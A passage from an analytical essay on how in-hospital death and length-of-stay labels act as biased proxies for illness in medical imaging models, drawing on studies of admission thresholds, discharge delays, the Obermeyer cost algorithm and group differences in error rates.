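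Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, tried to estimate these standards from 425,087 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, about half of which ended with the patient going home. Their model assumes that clinicians judge each patient's risk of death and compare it with two thresholds. Patients above the lower threshold go to a ward, and those above the higher one go to intensive care. The model predicts risk from recorded data such as heart rate, blood pressure and the patient's main complaint. It also allows for signs that clinicians can see but the database lacks, such as slurred speech. It estimates the thresholds from admissions and deaths together. If doctors admit fewer people from one group, and those admitted die more often, the model infers a higher threshold for that group.

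The estimated threshold for admission to intensive care was a 5.1 percent risk of death for women and 4.5 percent for men. For admission to a ward, it was 0.43 percent for women and 0.32 percent for men. Doctors sent 5.7 percent of women and 8.0 percent of men to intensive care, where 13.1 percent of the women and 12.4 percent of the men died. A higher threshold for women would raise their death rate in intensive care, which may help explain why the gap between men and women across whole hospitals disappears there.

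In an appendix, the team estimated thresholds by race:

| Group | Ward threshold | Intensive care threshold | Admitted to hospital | Admitted to intensive care | Died on a ward | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.8% | 6.4% | 39.4% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| Black | 0.3% | 3.9% | 39.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| White | 0.3% | 4.7% | 53.6% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 0.4% | 3.7% | 36.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 8.4% |

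Asian patients had the highest thresholds and the highest death rates, although doctors admitted them about as often as Black patients. If the thresholds are right, in-hospital death makes Asian patients look sicker, relative to other groups, than they are.

Admission rates matter more for Black and White patients. The table's figures work out to roughly 12 deaths per 1,000 emergency visits for White patients and 6 for Black patients, a ratio of about two to one. The ratio per admission is closer to one and a half to one, because doctors admitted a smaller share of Black patients and so their deaths are divided among fewer people. Admission therefore narrows the recorded gap but doesn't create it. Deaths per visit aren't a clean measure of illness either, since a group that goes to the emergency department more often for minor problems will have a lower rate.

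Sadhuka and colleagues warn that the differences between men and women are small and don't show that clinicians are biased. Women might, for example, arrive more often when intensive care is full. A bigger worry is the assumption that doctors admit people according to their risk of death. Many patients need a bed for an operation, for intravenous drugs or because nobody can look after them at home, and when the risk of death is 0.3 percent, it is rarely the main concern. The model also leaves out age in the emergency department, where staff can see roughly how old a patient is. White patients are older than Black patients in several of the cohorts with published ages, and doctors may admit older people more readily. The thresholds are best read as a sign that admission affects death rates, not as exact measurements of anyone's standards.

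A common shortcut is to assume that everyone who went home survived. The team tested this on simulated data, where the true effects were known. With the shortcut, the estimated effect of each patient characteristic was off by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.21 when patients who went home were left out and 0.06 with the team's own model. That model had an advantage because the simulated data followed its assumptions.

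Zhang and colleagues' X-ray data have the same gap. They include an older patient whom doctors admitted as a precaution but not a younger one with the same X-ray findings who was sent home.

### Is death still harder to get wrong than a report label?

A record of death is much less open to judgement than a reading of an X-ray. Clerks rarely disagree about whether a patient died, while about a third of the "No Finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR were wrong. Decisions to limit treatment also often affect only a patient's last hours. At Beth Israel Deaconess, the median time from a do-not-resuscitate decision to death was 7.9 hours for White patients and 10.3 hours for Black patients, which suggests that many of these patients were already dying.

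The reply is weaker for unconscious patients on life support, because a doctor's opinion can decide whether there is a death to record. It is also weaker where hospice use differs between groups. Using death within thirty days fixes the hospice problem, but it doesn't address withdrawal of treatment or patients who never had a hospital stay.

Mistakes in diagnostic labels are also easier to correct than mistakes that lead to a death. If a radiologist misses fluid around a lung, another can reread the film. But when treatment stops because a doctor wrongly expects a patient never to wake, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. Among Elmer and colleagues' cardiac arrest patients, a quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook happened within 37 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

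## What besides disease decides how long a patient stays?

Most hospital patients go home, some move to a nursing home or another hospital, a few leave against medical advice, and some die. The label "stayed at most 10 days" does not distinguish between these outcomes, so a patient who dies on day 2 gets the same label as one who goes home well that day. A patient who recovers in 6 days but waits until day 14 for a nursing home bed also gets the same label as one who needed 14 days of treatment.

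### When death cuts a stay short

Early deaths shorten hospital stays, which can make the oldest patients look like the healthiest. In the invented example below, younger and older patients have the same 10 percent chance of going home on any given day, but the daily risk of death is 0.5 percent for younger patients and 2 percent for older ones.

| Out of 100 patients | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
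| Go home within 10 days | 64 | 60 |
| Die within 10 days | 3 | 12 |
| Go home later | 31 | 23 |
| Die later | 2 | 5 |
| Share with the label "at most 10 days" | 67% | 72% |
| Same label, survivors only | 67% | 72% |
| Same label, with every death counted as a long stay | 64% | 60% |

The older patients recover no faster and die much more often, but more of them get the "healthy" label.

Researchers often leave out patients who died. Kutrani, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Hospital Frailty Risk Score to predict length of stay*, did this with records from a large hospital in Portsmouth, England, because death had cut those patients' stays short. In the example, leaving out the deaths doesn't help at all. A patient who needs 20 days in bed faces the daily risk of death for longer than one who needs 3, so a larger share of the patients who need long stays die, and the survivors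 seem to recover quickly.

Brock, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay*, add that no doctor knows at admission which patients will die, so nobody can tell then which patients an estimate for survivors applies to. They also simulated pairs of groups with 750 patients each. Patients in both groups had the same daily chance of discharge, but the daily risk of death was 50 percent higher in one group. When the team excluded deaths, 36 percent of the simulations showed a significant difference in discharge, compared with the about 5 percent expected by chance.

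Another repair is to count every death as a long stay. Brock and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten imaginary pneumonia patients. Within a week, five become stable enough to switch from intravenous drugs to tablets, two die, and three are still unstable. If the deaths are excluded, 5 of 8 patients (62 percent) became stable. If the deaths are counted as the worst outcome, 5 of 10 (50 percent) did. This repair puts the groups in my example in a sensible order, but it merges death with a long stay. If doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment and the patient dies on day 2, the stay is labeled long, so group differences in end-of-life decisions affect this label too.

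Statisticians usually prefer to treat death as a competing event, meaning one that prevents discharge from ever happening. They estimate the share of patients who have gone home by day $t$ as

$$\sum_{u=1}^{t} S(u-1)\,h(u)$$

where $S(u-1)$ is the share still in hospital at the end of the previous day and $h(u)$ is the chance that one of them goes home on day $u$. In the example, 10 of 100 older patients go home on the first day and 2 die. That leaves 88, of whom about 9 go home on the second day. By day 10 the total is 60, the same as when deaths count as long stays, and Brock and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when everyone has the same follow-up period. The competing-event method also gives the share who have died by each day.

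The drawback is that the model no longer predicts a single yes-or-no label. It has to predict both how the stay ends and when, as in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for COVID-19 Predictive Modeling Using Electronic Health Records* (2022).

In Zhang and colleagues' Boston X-ray data, the share of patients with long stays was 8.3 percentage points lower among those over 80 than among those aged 60 to 80. Early deaths can't plausibly explain the whole gap. The two groups' death rates differ by only 2.2 points, so if deaths came equally early at both ages, they would explain at most 2.2 points of the gap. To explain all of it, at least four in five deaths among the over-80s would have to occur within the first 10 days, and none of the deaths in the younger group could occur that early.

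Some very old patients may leave sooner because they already live in a nursing home. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* that patients from long-term care in Ontario, Canada, typically return after shorter stays, partly because policies protect their long-term care beds.

### Ready to leave, with nowhere to go

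Canadian hospitals record when a doctor, care manager or discharge planner decides that a patient no longer needs acute care but can't yet leave safely. Ghazalbash and colleagues report that these patients took up 17 percent of acute-care bed-days in Canada in 2022–2023, and between 6.8 and 26 percent depending on the province. Illness is unlikely to vary that much between provinces, so the supply of care outside hospitals, or how staff make this decision, probably explains much of the range.

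The team used about 9 million admissions of people aged 65 and over in Ontario to predict which patients would have a delayed discharge within 90 days. Their best model reached an AUROC of 0.82. The main reasons for high predictions were a need for care support, dementia, trouble moving around, and the region where the patient lived. A chest X-ray shows none of these directly. More than 80 percent of delayed patients in Ontario's acute hospitals are 65 or older, so a long-stay label reflects much more waiting for discharge in old patients than in young ones.

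Kutrani and colleagues found a similar pattern in Portsmouth. Their frailty score, which adds up points for diagnoses such as dementia, predicted stays of more than 90 days with an AUROC of 0.89, without any X-ray data. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the score includes diagnoses from the stay it is predicting, and a long stay gives staff more time to record them.

In the Portsmouth data, the median age was 66 for all admissions, 80 for stays of more than 10 days and 77 for stays of more than 90. Men and women were about equally likely to stay more than 10 days (6.5 and 6.3 percent of admissions), but men were nearly 40 percent more likely to stay more than 90. These figures cover only survivors whom the hospital had also admitted in the previous two years. Elsewhere, men stayed 1.2 days longer than women in *Disparities in outcomes of COVID-19 hospitalizations in native American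 individuals*, while *The Impact of Socioeconomic Inequities and Small-Area Deprivation on Child Inpatient Care* reports no significant difference between boys and girls.

Having someone at home can also shorten a stay. In *Revisiting Hospital Length of Stay* (2015), a study of 8,718 patients in one US healthcare network, unmarried patients stayed 22 percent longer than married ones. A spouse who can cook and help with stairs may let a patient go home earlier, but marriage is only a rough sign of help at home, and unmarried patients may also differ in health.

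### Race, income and 1.4 million discharges

The largest direct comparison by race and income comes from New York State. In *Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay*, Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim (2021) analyzed 1,432,683 medical and surgical discharges from 2014. They included only adults who left alive after at least one day, and excluded homeless patients. They adjusted for age, sex, insurance, chronic illnesses, risk of death, and the urgency and timing of the admission, and compared patients within the same hospital and the same diagnosis group, a category used for billing. They measured income by the median household income of the patient's ZIP code.

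| Adjusted average stay, in days | Went home | Went elsewhere, such as a nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4.98 | 6.74 |
| Black | 5.23 | 6.97 |
| Hispanic | 4.96 | 6.77 |
| "Other" | 5.01 | 6.92 |
| Poorest quarter of ZIP codes | 5.09 | 6.83 |
| Wealthiest quarter of ZIP codes | 4.92 | 6.77 |

Black patients stayed about a quarter of a day longer than White patients, whether they went home or elsewhere. Hispanic patients' length of stay did not differ significantly from White patients'. Patients from the poorest areas stayed 0.16 days longer than those from the wealthiest if they went home, and 0.06 days longer if they didn't.

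Length of stay varied much more with where patients went after the hospital than with race or income. White patients who went somewhere other than home stayed 1.76 days longer than those who went home, about seven times the gap between Black and White patients. Ghosh and colleagues note that patients who go elsewhere are typically sicker, and that arranging the move involves tasks such as checking insurance. White patients went elsewhere more often (26 percent, against 23 percent of Black and 18 percent of Hispanic patients), which lengthens their average stay in the unadjusted data.

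The racial gap in length of stay was 0.25 days for patients who went home and 0.23 for the others. It should be wider among patients who went to nursing homes if slow transfers there caused it. Ghosh and Ibrahim (2020), in *Racial/Ethnic variations in discharge destination after inpatient care*, also found no sign that the effect of race on length of stay depended on the destination. They used a sample of 176,686 discharges from the same state and year, so their study is more a second analysis of similar data than independent confirmation.

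Ghosh and colleagues suggest that mistrust between patients and staff, or unconscious bias, may delay agreement about going home, but their records contain no measure of either. The pattern reversed for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Among those who went home, Black patients stayed 0.04 days less than White patients, and Hispanic patients 0.19 days less. An explanation based on mistrust or bias would also have to account for this reversal. The team suggests that White patients who joined Medicaid when New York expanded it in 2014 may have been sicker than the adjustment could capture.

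A quarter-day difference in average stay can have a small or a noticeable effect on a yes-or-no label. If every Black patient stayed six hours longer, few more would cross a 10-day cutoff. If one Black patient in 40 stayed 10 days longer and the rest were unaffected, the average would rise by the same amount, but long stays could be 2.5 percentage points more common. The adjusted averages can't distinguish these cases. They also leave out differences between hospitals, which affect the label. If Black patients more often go to hospitals that discharge everyone slowly, more of them will have long stays, even if each hospital treats all its patients alike.

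### How much of a gap is illness?

Unadjusted gaps in length of stay can be much larger than adjusted ones. Awad, Al Qudah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial Disparities in Transcatheter Edge-to-Edge Repair Versus Open Mitral Valve Surgery*, studied 26,456 US hospital stays for procedures on the heart's mitral valve. Black patients stayed 7.9 days on average (7.9 in the paper's table, 7.8 in its text) and White patients 5.6. After adjustment for illness, insurance, income, the hospital and other factors, Black patients' stays were 6 percent longer (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 12 percent). Six percent of 5.6 days is about a third of a day, so the adjustment removed roughly 85 percent of the 2.3-day gap.

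The Black patients were younger (62 against 70 years on average), but more of them had heart failure (76 against 59 percent) and chronic kidney disease (41 against 22 percent). More of them also arrived as emergencies or transfers instead of for planned treatment. The adjustment may go too far because it includes a severity score that the hospital calculates from the diagnoses recorded during the stay. If worse care led to complications, the model could count those complications as illness.

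A long stay can be a biased proxy for a particular finding even if illness explains nearly all of the gap between groups. All the patients in this study had a valve problem that needed treatment, and Black patients stayed longer partly because of kidney disease. A researcher who used long stays to estimate how many patients had valve disease would overestimate the number of Black patients with it, because long stays caused by kidney disease would be counted as valve disease.

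A label based on a length-of-stay cutoff has the same problem. After bypass surgery, 31.2 percent of Black patients and 20.1 percent of White patients stayed more than 11 days, according to *Racial and socioeconomic disparities in postoperative outcomes following coronary artery bypass grafting*. These rates are unadjusted, and Black patients also more often had complications (41.5 against 32.2 percent).

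### Language, and leaving early

The evidence is mixed on whether patients who don't speak the hospital's main language stay longer. *Associations Between Patients' Primary Spoken Language and Perioperative Outcomes After Hip Fracture* compared patients whose main language was English with similar patients whose main language was not. The patients who mainly spoke another language stayed 0.95 days longer when surgeons fixed the broken bone in place, but 1.04 days less when surgeons replaced the joint. The joint replacement comparison included only 140 patients who mainly spoke another language, and its confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 1.99 days less, so the true difference could be close to zero.

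The effect of interpreters on length of stay is also unclear. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* reviews an Australian study in which stays were less than half as long when patients had an interpreter only in the emergency department, and more than twice as long when they had one only on the ward. An interpreter is unlikely to double a hospital stay, and patients who stay longer have more chances to see one.

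Leaving against medical advice has the opposite effect on the label, because a sick patient who walks out on day 2 counts as a short stay. About 2.4 percent of patients in Ghosh and Ibrahim's sample left this way, and *How does discharge against medical advice affect risk of mortality* (Alagappan, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) reports 3 percent at a large British hospital. *Racial Differences in Length of Stay* (Tawk and Dutton, 2015) examined 45,948 such departures from US hospitals between 1988 and 2006, about 70 percent of which happened within three days. Men accounted for 59 percent and people aged 18 to 44 for 57 percent, so the label is most likely to miss illness in younger men.

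Tawk and Dutton also report that, after adjustment, the expected time to leaving against advice was 20 percent shorter for Black patients than for White patients. Their model treats patients who went home normally as people who might still have walked out later, so a group in which more people walk out gets a shorter expected time, even if those patients don't leave any sooner. Among patients who did walk out, 71 percent of White patients and 62 percent of Black patients left within three days.

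Patients leaving against medical advice have little overall effect on a long-stay label. If they make up 2 percent of a group, they can lower its share of long stays by at most 2 percentage points, and by that much only if all of them would otherwise have stayed past the cutoff.

### Starting the clock at the X-ray

One of Zhang and colleagues' labels measures length of stay from the X-ray rather than from admission, which changes how ill some groups look. In the Boston images, long stays were 7.2 percentage points less common among Black patients than among White patients when measured from admission, and 4.1 points less common when measured from the X-ray.

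Counting the stay from the X-ray instead of from admission makes the problem with deaths worse. Suppose a patient has an X-ray every day and dies on day 15. With a 10-day cutoff counted from admission, all 15 images get the "long stay" label. With a 7-day cutoff counted from the X-ray, the images from day 8 onwards get the "short stay" label, so images from the patient's last week of life count as healthy.

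It doesn't remove discharge delays either, because patients usually wait at the end of a stay. If a patient needs 8 days of treatment and then waits 9 days for a nursing home, an X-ray on day 8 gets the "long stay" label only because of the wait.

*Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction* (2020) uses a target for intensive care patients that is updated every hour, the time left until discharge or death. This can follow a patient's recovery more closely than one label for a whole stay, but the target also shrinks as a dying patient nears death. A researcher who wants it to measure recovery would still have to separate stays that end in discharge from those that end in death.

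### Which findings suit a length-of-stay label?

Length of stay is most useful for an acute illness that keeps people in bed until it improves, such as pneumonia. Brock and colleagues followed 1,635 pneumonia patients aged 65 or older at 40 hospitals in 10 countries. Patients in the second most severe risk class were discharged alive sooner than those in the most severe one, so time to discharge reflects how ill they were. But 20 percent of the patients in the most severe class died in hospital by day 14, so a label that counts early deaths as short stays would group many of the sickest patients with the healthier ones.

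Pneumonia researchers can also use a better measure than length of stay. Brock and colleagues describe the time until a patient's cough and breathing improve, the temperature stays below 37.8°C for at least 8 hours, the white blood cell count starts returning to normal, and the patient can eat and drink. A patient can meet these criteria and still wait a week in the hospital for a nursing home place. Researchers need detailed records to calculate this time, while a discharge date is available for almost everyone.

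Fluid around the lung or a collapsed lung can also lengthen a stay, but length of stay is a weaker proxy for these conditions because treatment depends on whether doctors notice them.

Length of stay is a poor substitute for a diagnostic label in patients with fractures because it depends on surgery, on whether patients can walk, and on where they can go next. Which groups stay longer also varies between studies. Bozzay, Churovich and colleagues (2025), in *Do Race, Insurance Status, and Income Factors Impact Pathologic Fracture Presentation*, found longer stays among Black and Hispanic patients who had surgery for bones that cancer had broken or was about to break. Patients with Medicaid or no insurance also stayed longer. In *Diagnostic accuracy and risk stratification of the score for trauma triage*, a study of older adults hurt in falls, Black and Hispanic patients stayed a day less than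 White patients after adjustment. Patients at high risk of death in that study did not stay longer than those at moderate risk, perhaps because some died early.

Length of stay mostly measures things other than whether a chest X-ray would be labeled "No Finding". A person with dementia and a clear X-ray may wait weeks for a nursing home, while someone with a small scar on the lung goes home the next day. Hospitals that record when a patient is medically ready to leave, as Canadian ones do, could subtract the days spent waiting. The remaining days would still reflect illnesses outside the chest.

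## What does a model trained on these outcomes inherit?

A model trained on in-hospital death learns whatever leads a hospital to record a death, including decisions about care. Better training doesn't help, because a model that predicted recorded deaths perfectly would also reproduce the effects of those decisions. Suppose a hospital wants to find patients with a certain condition but has no reliable diagnostic label, so it trains a model on death.

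### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Let $q$ be the chance that a patient has the finding, given everything the X-ray shows. As in the earlier example with groups A and B, patients without the finding have a 3 percent risk of death, and the finding adds 12 percentage points in group A and 8 in group B. Care decisions could cause such a difference, for example if doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment more often in group A. The risk of death, in percent, is then

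$$\text{group A: } 3 + 12q \qquad\qquad \text{group B: } 3 + 8q$$

The hospital orders a second reading for every patient with a predicted risk of at least 9 percent. A model given each patient's group predicts the risk of death exactly, so it flags group A patients when $q$ is at least 0.5 but group B patients only when $q$ is at least 0.75.

If the model isn't given the group, and there are equal numbers of patients from both groups at each value of $q$, it learns the average risk, $3 + 10q$ percent, and flags every patient with $q$ of at least 0.6. Patients who are equally likely to have the finding are now flagged alike, but the predicted risk of death is wrong for both groups. At $q = 0.6$ the model predicts 9 percent, while the actual risk is 10.2 percent in group A and 7.8 percent in group B. This model would fail a calibration test against recorded deaths within each group, and the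 model that is given the group would pass.

The next table assumes that $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A lower Brier score means a better prediction.

| | Model knows the group | Model doesn't know the group |
|---|---|---|
| Flags group A from | $q = 0.50$ | $q = 0.60$ |
| Flags group B from | $q = 0.75$ | $q = 0.60$ |
| Finds, of group A patients with the finding | 75% | 64% |
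| Finds, of group B patients with the finding | 44% | 64% |
| Brier score for death | 0.0726 | 0.0728 |

Using patients' group to predict death improves the prediction by about 0.2 percent, but it causes the hospital to miss nearly a third of the group B patients it would otherwise have found.

A model here cannot both predict each group's deaths correctly and give equal scores to patients with equal chances of the finding. If it predicts deaths correctly, a score of $s$ percent corresponds to $q = (s-3)/12$ in group A and $q = (s-3)/8$ in group B. At any score above 3, a group B patient is therefore one and a half times as likely to have the finding as a group A patient with the same score. The model could do both only if the finding added the same risk of death in each group.

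Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general result about two models trained on the same proxy, one of which has extra inputs. The model with extra inputs predicts the true outcome worse, as measured by mean squared error, if its predictions have a negative or zero correlation with the true outcome among people who are otherwise alike. In the example, group membership has no correlation with the finding among patients with the same $q$, so adding it can only make the predictions worse.

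In their example, two defendants have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model trained on arrests still gives that person the higher score, because the police there are more likely to make another arrest. Past hospital stays could mislead a model in the same way. If two patients have had equally long stays, and one lives where nursing home places are scarce, that patient was probably less ill but is more likely to have another long stay.

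The usual advice to give a model as much information as possible holds if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise.

### Health costs in place of health needs

The cost algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues, is a real case of the same conflict. It helped choose patients for programs that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Each year it used a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict the patient's total costs for the following year. It did not use race.

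The team studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

The algorithm was close to fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs the following year ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

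Both results follow from the difference in spending. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts costs correctly must therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

The team then trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

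| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Avoidable costs, the label closest to a hospital outcome, fall in between. A developer who looked only at accuracy might miss this difference and consider all three labels acceptable, because each model does best on its own label and none does badly on the others.

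Doctors made the final decision about most enrollments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each score band. If the program had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2 percent would have been Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with costs reduced this excess to 7,758.

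The count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how ill they are, so the real gap may be larger.

### What happened when researchers added race

Mhasawade and colleagues used this case to test what happens when a developer uses a biased label to measure and improve a model's fairness. They used a synthetic version of the original records, released by Obermeyer's team, that covers 48,784 patient-years. They trained a linear model to predict medical costs, first without race as an input and then with it, and treated the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health.

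When the model did not use race, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted costs would conclude that the model was unfair to White patients because its scores were too low for their later costs. Adding race made the two groups' costs equal at the 55th percentile, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions.

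The first model had overestimated Black patients' costs, which raised their scores and offset part of the bias in the label. Adding race as an input removed the overestimate, so Black patients had to be even sicker to reach the same score. This resembles the move from $q = 0.6$ to $q = 0.75$ for group B in the example. The paper presents the results as curves and doesn't give numbers for the size of either gap.

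The commercial algorithm had roughly equal costs across races without using race, probably because its detailed record of past costs already contained much of the same information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the same synthetic data to train two models to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and one with 128. The smaller model used only current health and left out past costs, race, sex and age. At every program size, it identified more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year and enrolled more Black patients. Because the team removed past costs and demographic information together, the comparison doesn't show how much each removal contributed.

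### Case managers for patients who would leave early

A length-of-stay model in Chicago nearly caused a similar problem, which Marshall Chin, a professor of health care ethics, describes in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The hospital wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready, so its data team planned to predict who was likely to leave early and assign those patients a case manager to remove anything that might delay their discharge.

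The first version used clinical data. Adding the patient's ZIP code made the predictions more accurate, because people from poor or mostly Black neighborhoods tended to stay longer. The hospital would therefore have sent its case managers mainly to White, better educated and wealthier patients. The data team noticed the problem before this happened and took it to the hospital's diversity and equity staff. Chin gives no figures, so it isn't clear how many patients the ZIP code would have affected.

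The label was accurate in this case, since patients from poorer areas did stay longer. The mistake was to treat an early discharge as a sign that someone would benefit from a case manager. A patient who has nobody at home and is waiting for a nursing home place would probably benefit more than one who will soon be discharged anyway. If the hospital had sent case managers to the patients with the longest predicted stays, using ZIP code in the prediction would have directed help toward poorer neighborhoods.

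Which group a biased label harms therefore depends on how the hospital uses the score. In the example with groups A and B, group B is at a disadvantage if a high score leads to a second reading. If a high score instead led doctors to suggest limiting treatment, group A would be at a disadvantage, because its patients would reach the threshold with a lower chance of having the finding.

### Leaving out race, sex and age

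The Chicago team could delete the ZIP code, but a developer who works with X-rays can't do the same with race, because the image itself contains information about it. *Reading Race* (2021) reports that standard models can learn to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, even when researchers crop the images or add noise. Clinical experts can't do this. The researchers ruled out some simple explanations, such as differences in disease rates. They warn that radiologists would be unable to tell if a model were using race to misclassify patients.

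Most of the gap can return even if the model isn't given the group and can only infer it imperfectly. Suppose that the image in the earlier example lets a model guess the group correctly 90 percent of the time, whatever the value of $q$. Among patients who look like group A, the average risk of death is $3 + 11.6q$ percent, and among those who look like group B it is $3 + 8.4q$ percent. The model then flags patients who look like group A when $q$ is at least 0.52, and those who look like group B when $q$ is at least 0.71. As a result, it flags 71 percent of the group A patients who have the finding and 51 percent of the group B patients who have it.

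Models trained on diagnostic labels learn demographic information even though they aren't trained to predict it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* trained models to detect findings such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, then froze the part of each model that processes the image and trained only a new final layer to predict the patient's age, race or sex. The frozen part contained substantial information about all three.

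*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* applied the same method to age and found a weaker result. The frozen models predicted a patient's age with an average error of 11 to 12 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a model trained specifically to predict age. Models trained on findings therefore retained some of the image's information about age but lost much of it.

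A model can contain information about race without using it to detect disease. The best evidence that some models do use it is indirect. Trafton reports in MIT News that the models in the *limits* study that best predicted demographic characteristics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. A third factor, such as how the hospital took the images, could explain this correlation. *Drop the shortcuts* comes closer to a test because it altered chest X-rays and brain scans to disguise demographic information, and the models became fairer. But altering an image can also change other things that a model relies on.

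All of these models learned from diagnostic labels. Training on outcomes would reward a model for recognizing a patient's group whenever the outcome is more common in some groups than others for reasons the image doesn't otherwise show. Age is the clearest case. In the Boston X-ray data of Zhang and colleagues, patients over 80 had the most abnormal images but the fewest long stays. A model trained on long stays could lower its error by recognizing very old patients and giving them lower scores. If a hospital read the score as a measure of illness, its oldest patients would look healthier than they are.

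Recognizing age isn't always harmful. Old people are more likely to die of pneumonia, so a model should take age into account if the hospital wants to predict death. Meng and colleagues argue that an intensive care score that ignores age could overestimate the risk for young patients and lead to unnecessary treatment.

Patterns that a model learns in one hospital can also fail in another. According to Trafton, the *limits* study reduced the gaps between groups in models trained on X-rays from Boston. On five other datasets, the same models kept their high overall accuracy, but some again had large gaps. Outcome labels may transfer even less well than diagnostic labels, since length of stay depends on local conditions such as the supply of nursing home places.

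### One threshold for everyone

A hospital that acts on a score usually applies the same threshold to all patients. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, studied the effect of this in 117 chest X-ray models. They trained a simple classifier for each of 13 findings on the output of each of nine publicly available image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). They set each model's threshold to catch 80 percent of positive cases in a validation sample, then used that threshold for every group.

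In MIMIC-CXR and in the Stanford data, they found no significant difference between races in AUROC for any of the 117 models. False positive rates did differ:

| | MIMIC-CXR | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Typical gap between the highest and lowest group, per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |
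| Gap expected by chance | 4 | 3 |

Groups with a low false positive rate often also had the most missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of images without the finding from Hispanic patients and 28% from White patients. It caught 50% of images with the finding from Hispanic patients and 70% from White patients. The same threshold flags fewer images from a group whose scores are lower overall. Differences in the share of findings caught were not significant within either hospital, though, so the higher rate of missed findings is less certain.

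The model given each patient's group in the earlier example behaves the same way. It ranks patients within each group perfectly by their chance of having the finding, so the two groups have the same AUROC. But at the 9 percent threshold, it finds 75 percent of group A's cases and 44 percent of group B's, and it wrongly flags 25 percent of unaffected patients in group A and 6 percent in group B. An evaluation that reported only AUROC would not show these differences.

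A gap in error rates between groups doesn't prove that the scores are biased, because correct scores can produce one too. Suppose that half of the patients in one group have a 60 percent chance of the finding and half have a 20 percent chance. In a second group, only a fifth have the 60 percent chance, and the rest have the 20 percent chance. The model's scores match each patient's chance exactly, and the hospital acts on any score above 50 percent. Among patients without the finding, the hospital would then act on a third of those in the first group and a ninth of those in the second.

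| Out of 100 patients | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the finding | 40 | 28 |
| Have the finding and exceed the threshold | 30 (75%) | 12 (43%) |
| Don't have the finding | 60 | 72 |
| Don't have the finding but exceed the threshold | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

Patients with the same chance of illness get the same treatment, yet the error rates differ widely because illness is more common in the first group. Lotfinia and colleagues didn't examine whether equal scores meant equal chances of having the finding, so their results can't separate this explanation from a bias in the scores. The labels are a third possible explanation, because the tests count a finding as absent if the report didn't mention it. If reports omit more findings in one group, some of that group's "false" positives are correct.

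The gaps did not depend on the encoders' training either. They appeared with encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each race, and even with an encoder whose weights were random. In every case, the final classifier still learned from the hospitals' labels.

The study also showed that results can depend heavily on whether researchers analyze patients or images. The team shuffled race at random among patients, so any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a statistically significant gap in false positive rates 52 percent of the time. When the team resampled whole patients, this happened 5 percent of the time, as expected. The error bars of Zhang and colleagues may have the same problem.

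### Mortality models that passed a fairness test

Some developers have called their mortality models fair because the errors were similar across groups. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* (Allen, Mataraso and colleagues, 2020), from the company Dascena and several hospitals, used data on 28,460 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III. It compared the share of deaths that the model missed among White and non-White patients. Fairness researchers call equality on this measure "equal opportunity".

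| Model or score | Difference in share of deaths missed | P value |
|---|---|---|
| The new model | 1.6 points | 0.20 |
| APACHE, an existing severity score | 1.9 points | 0.11 or 0.17 (the paper gives both) |
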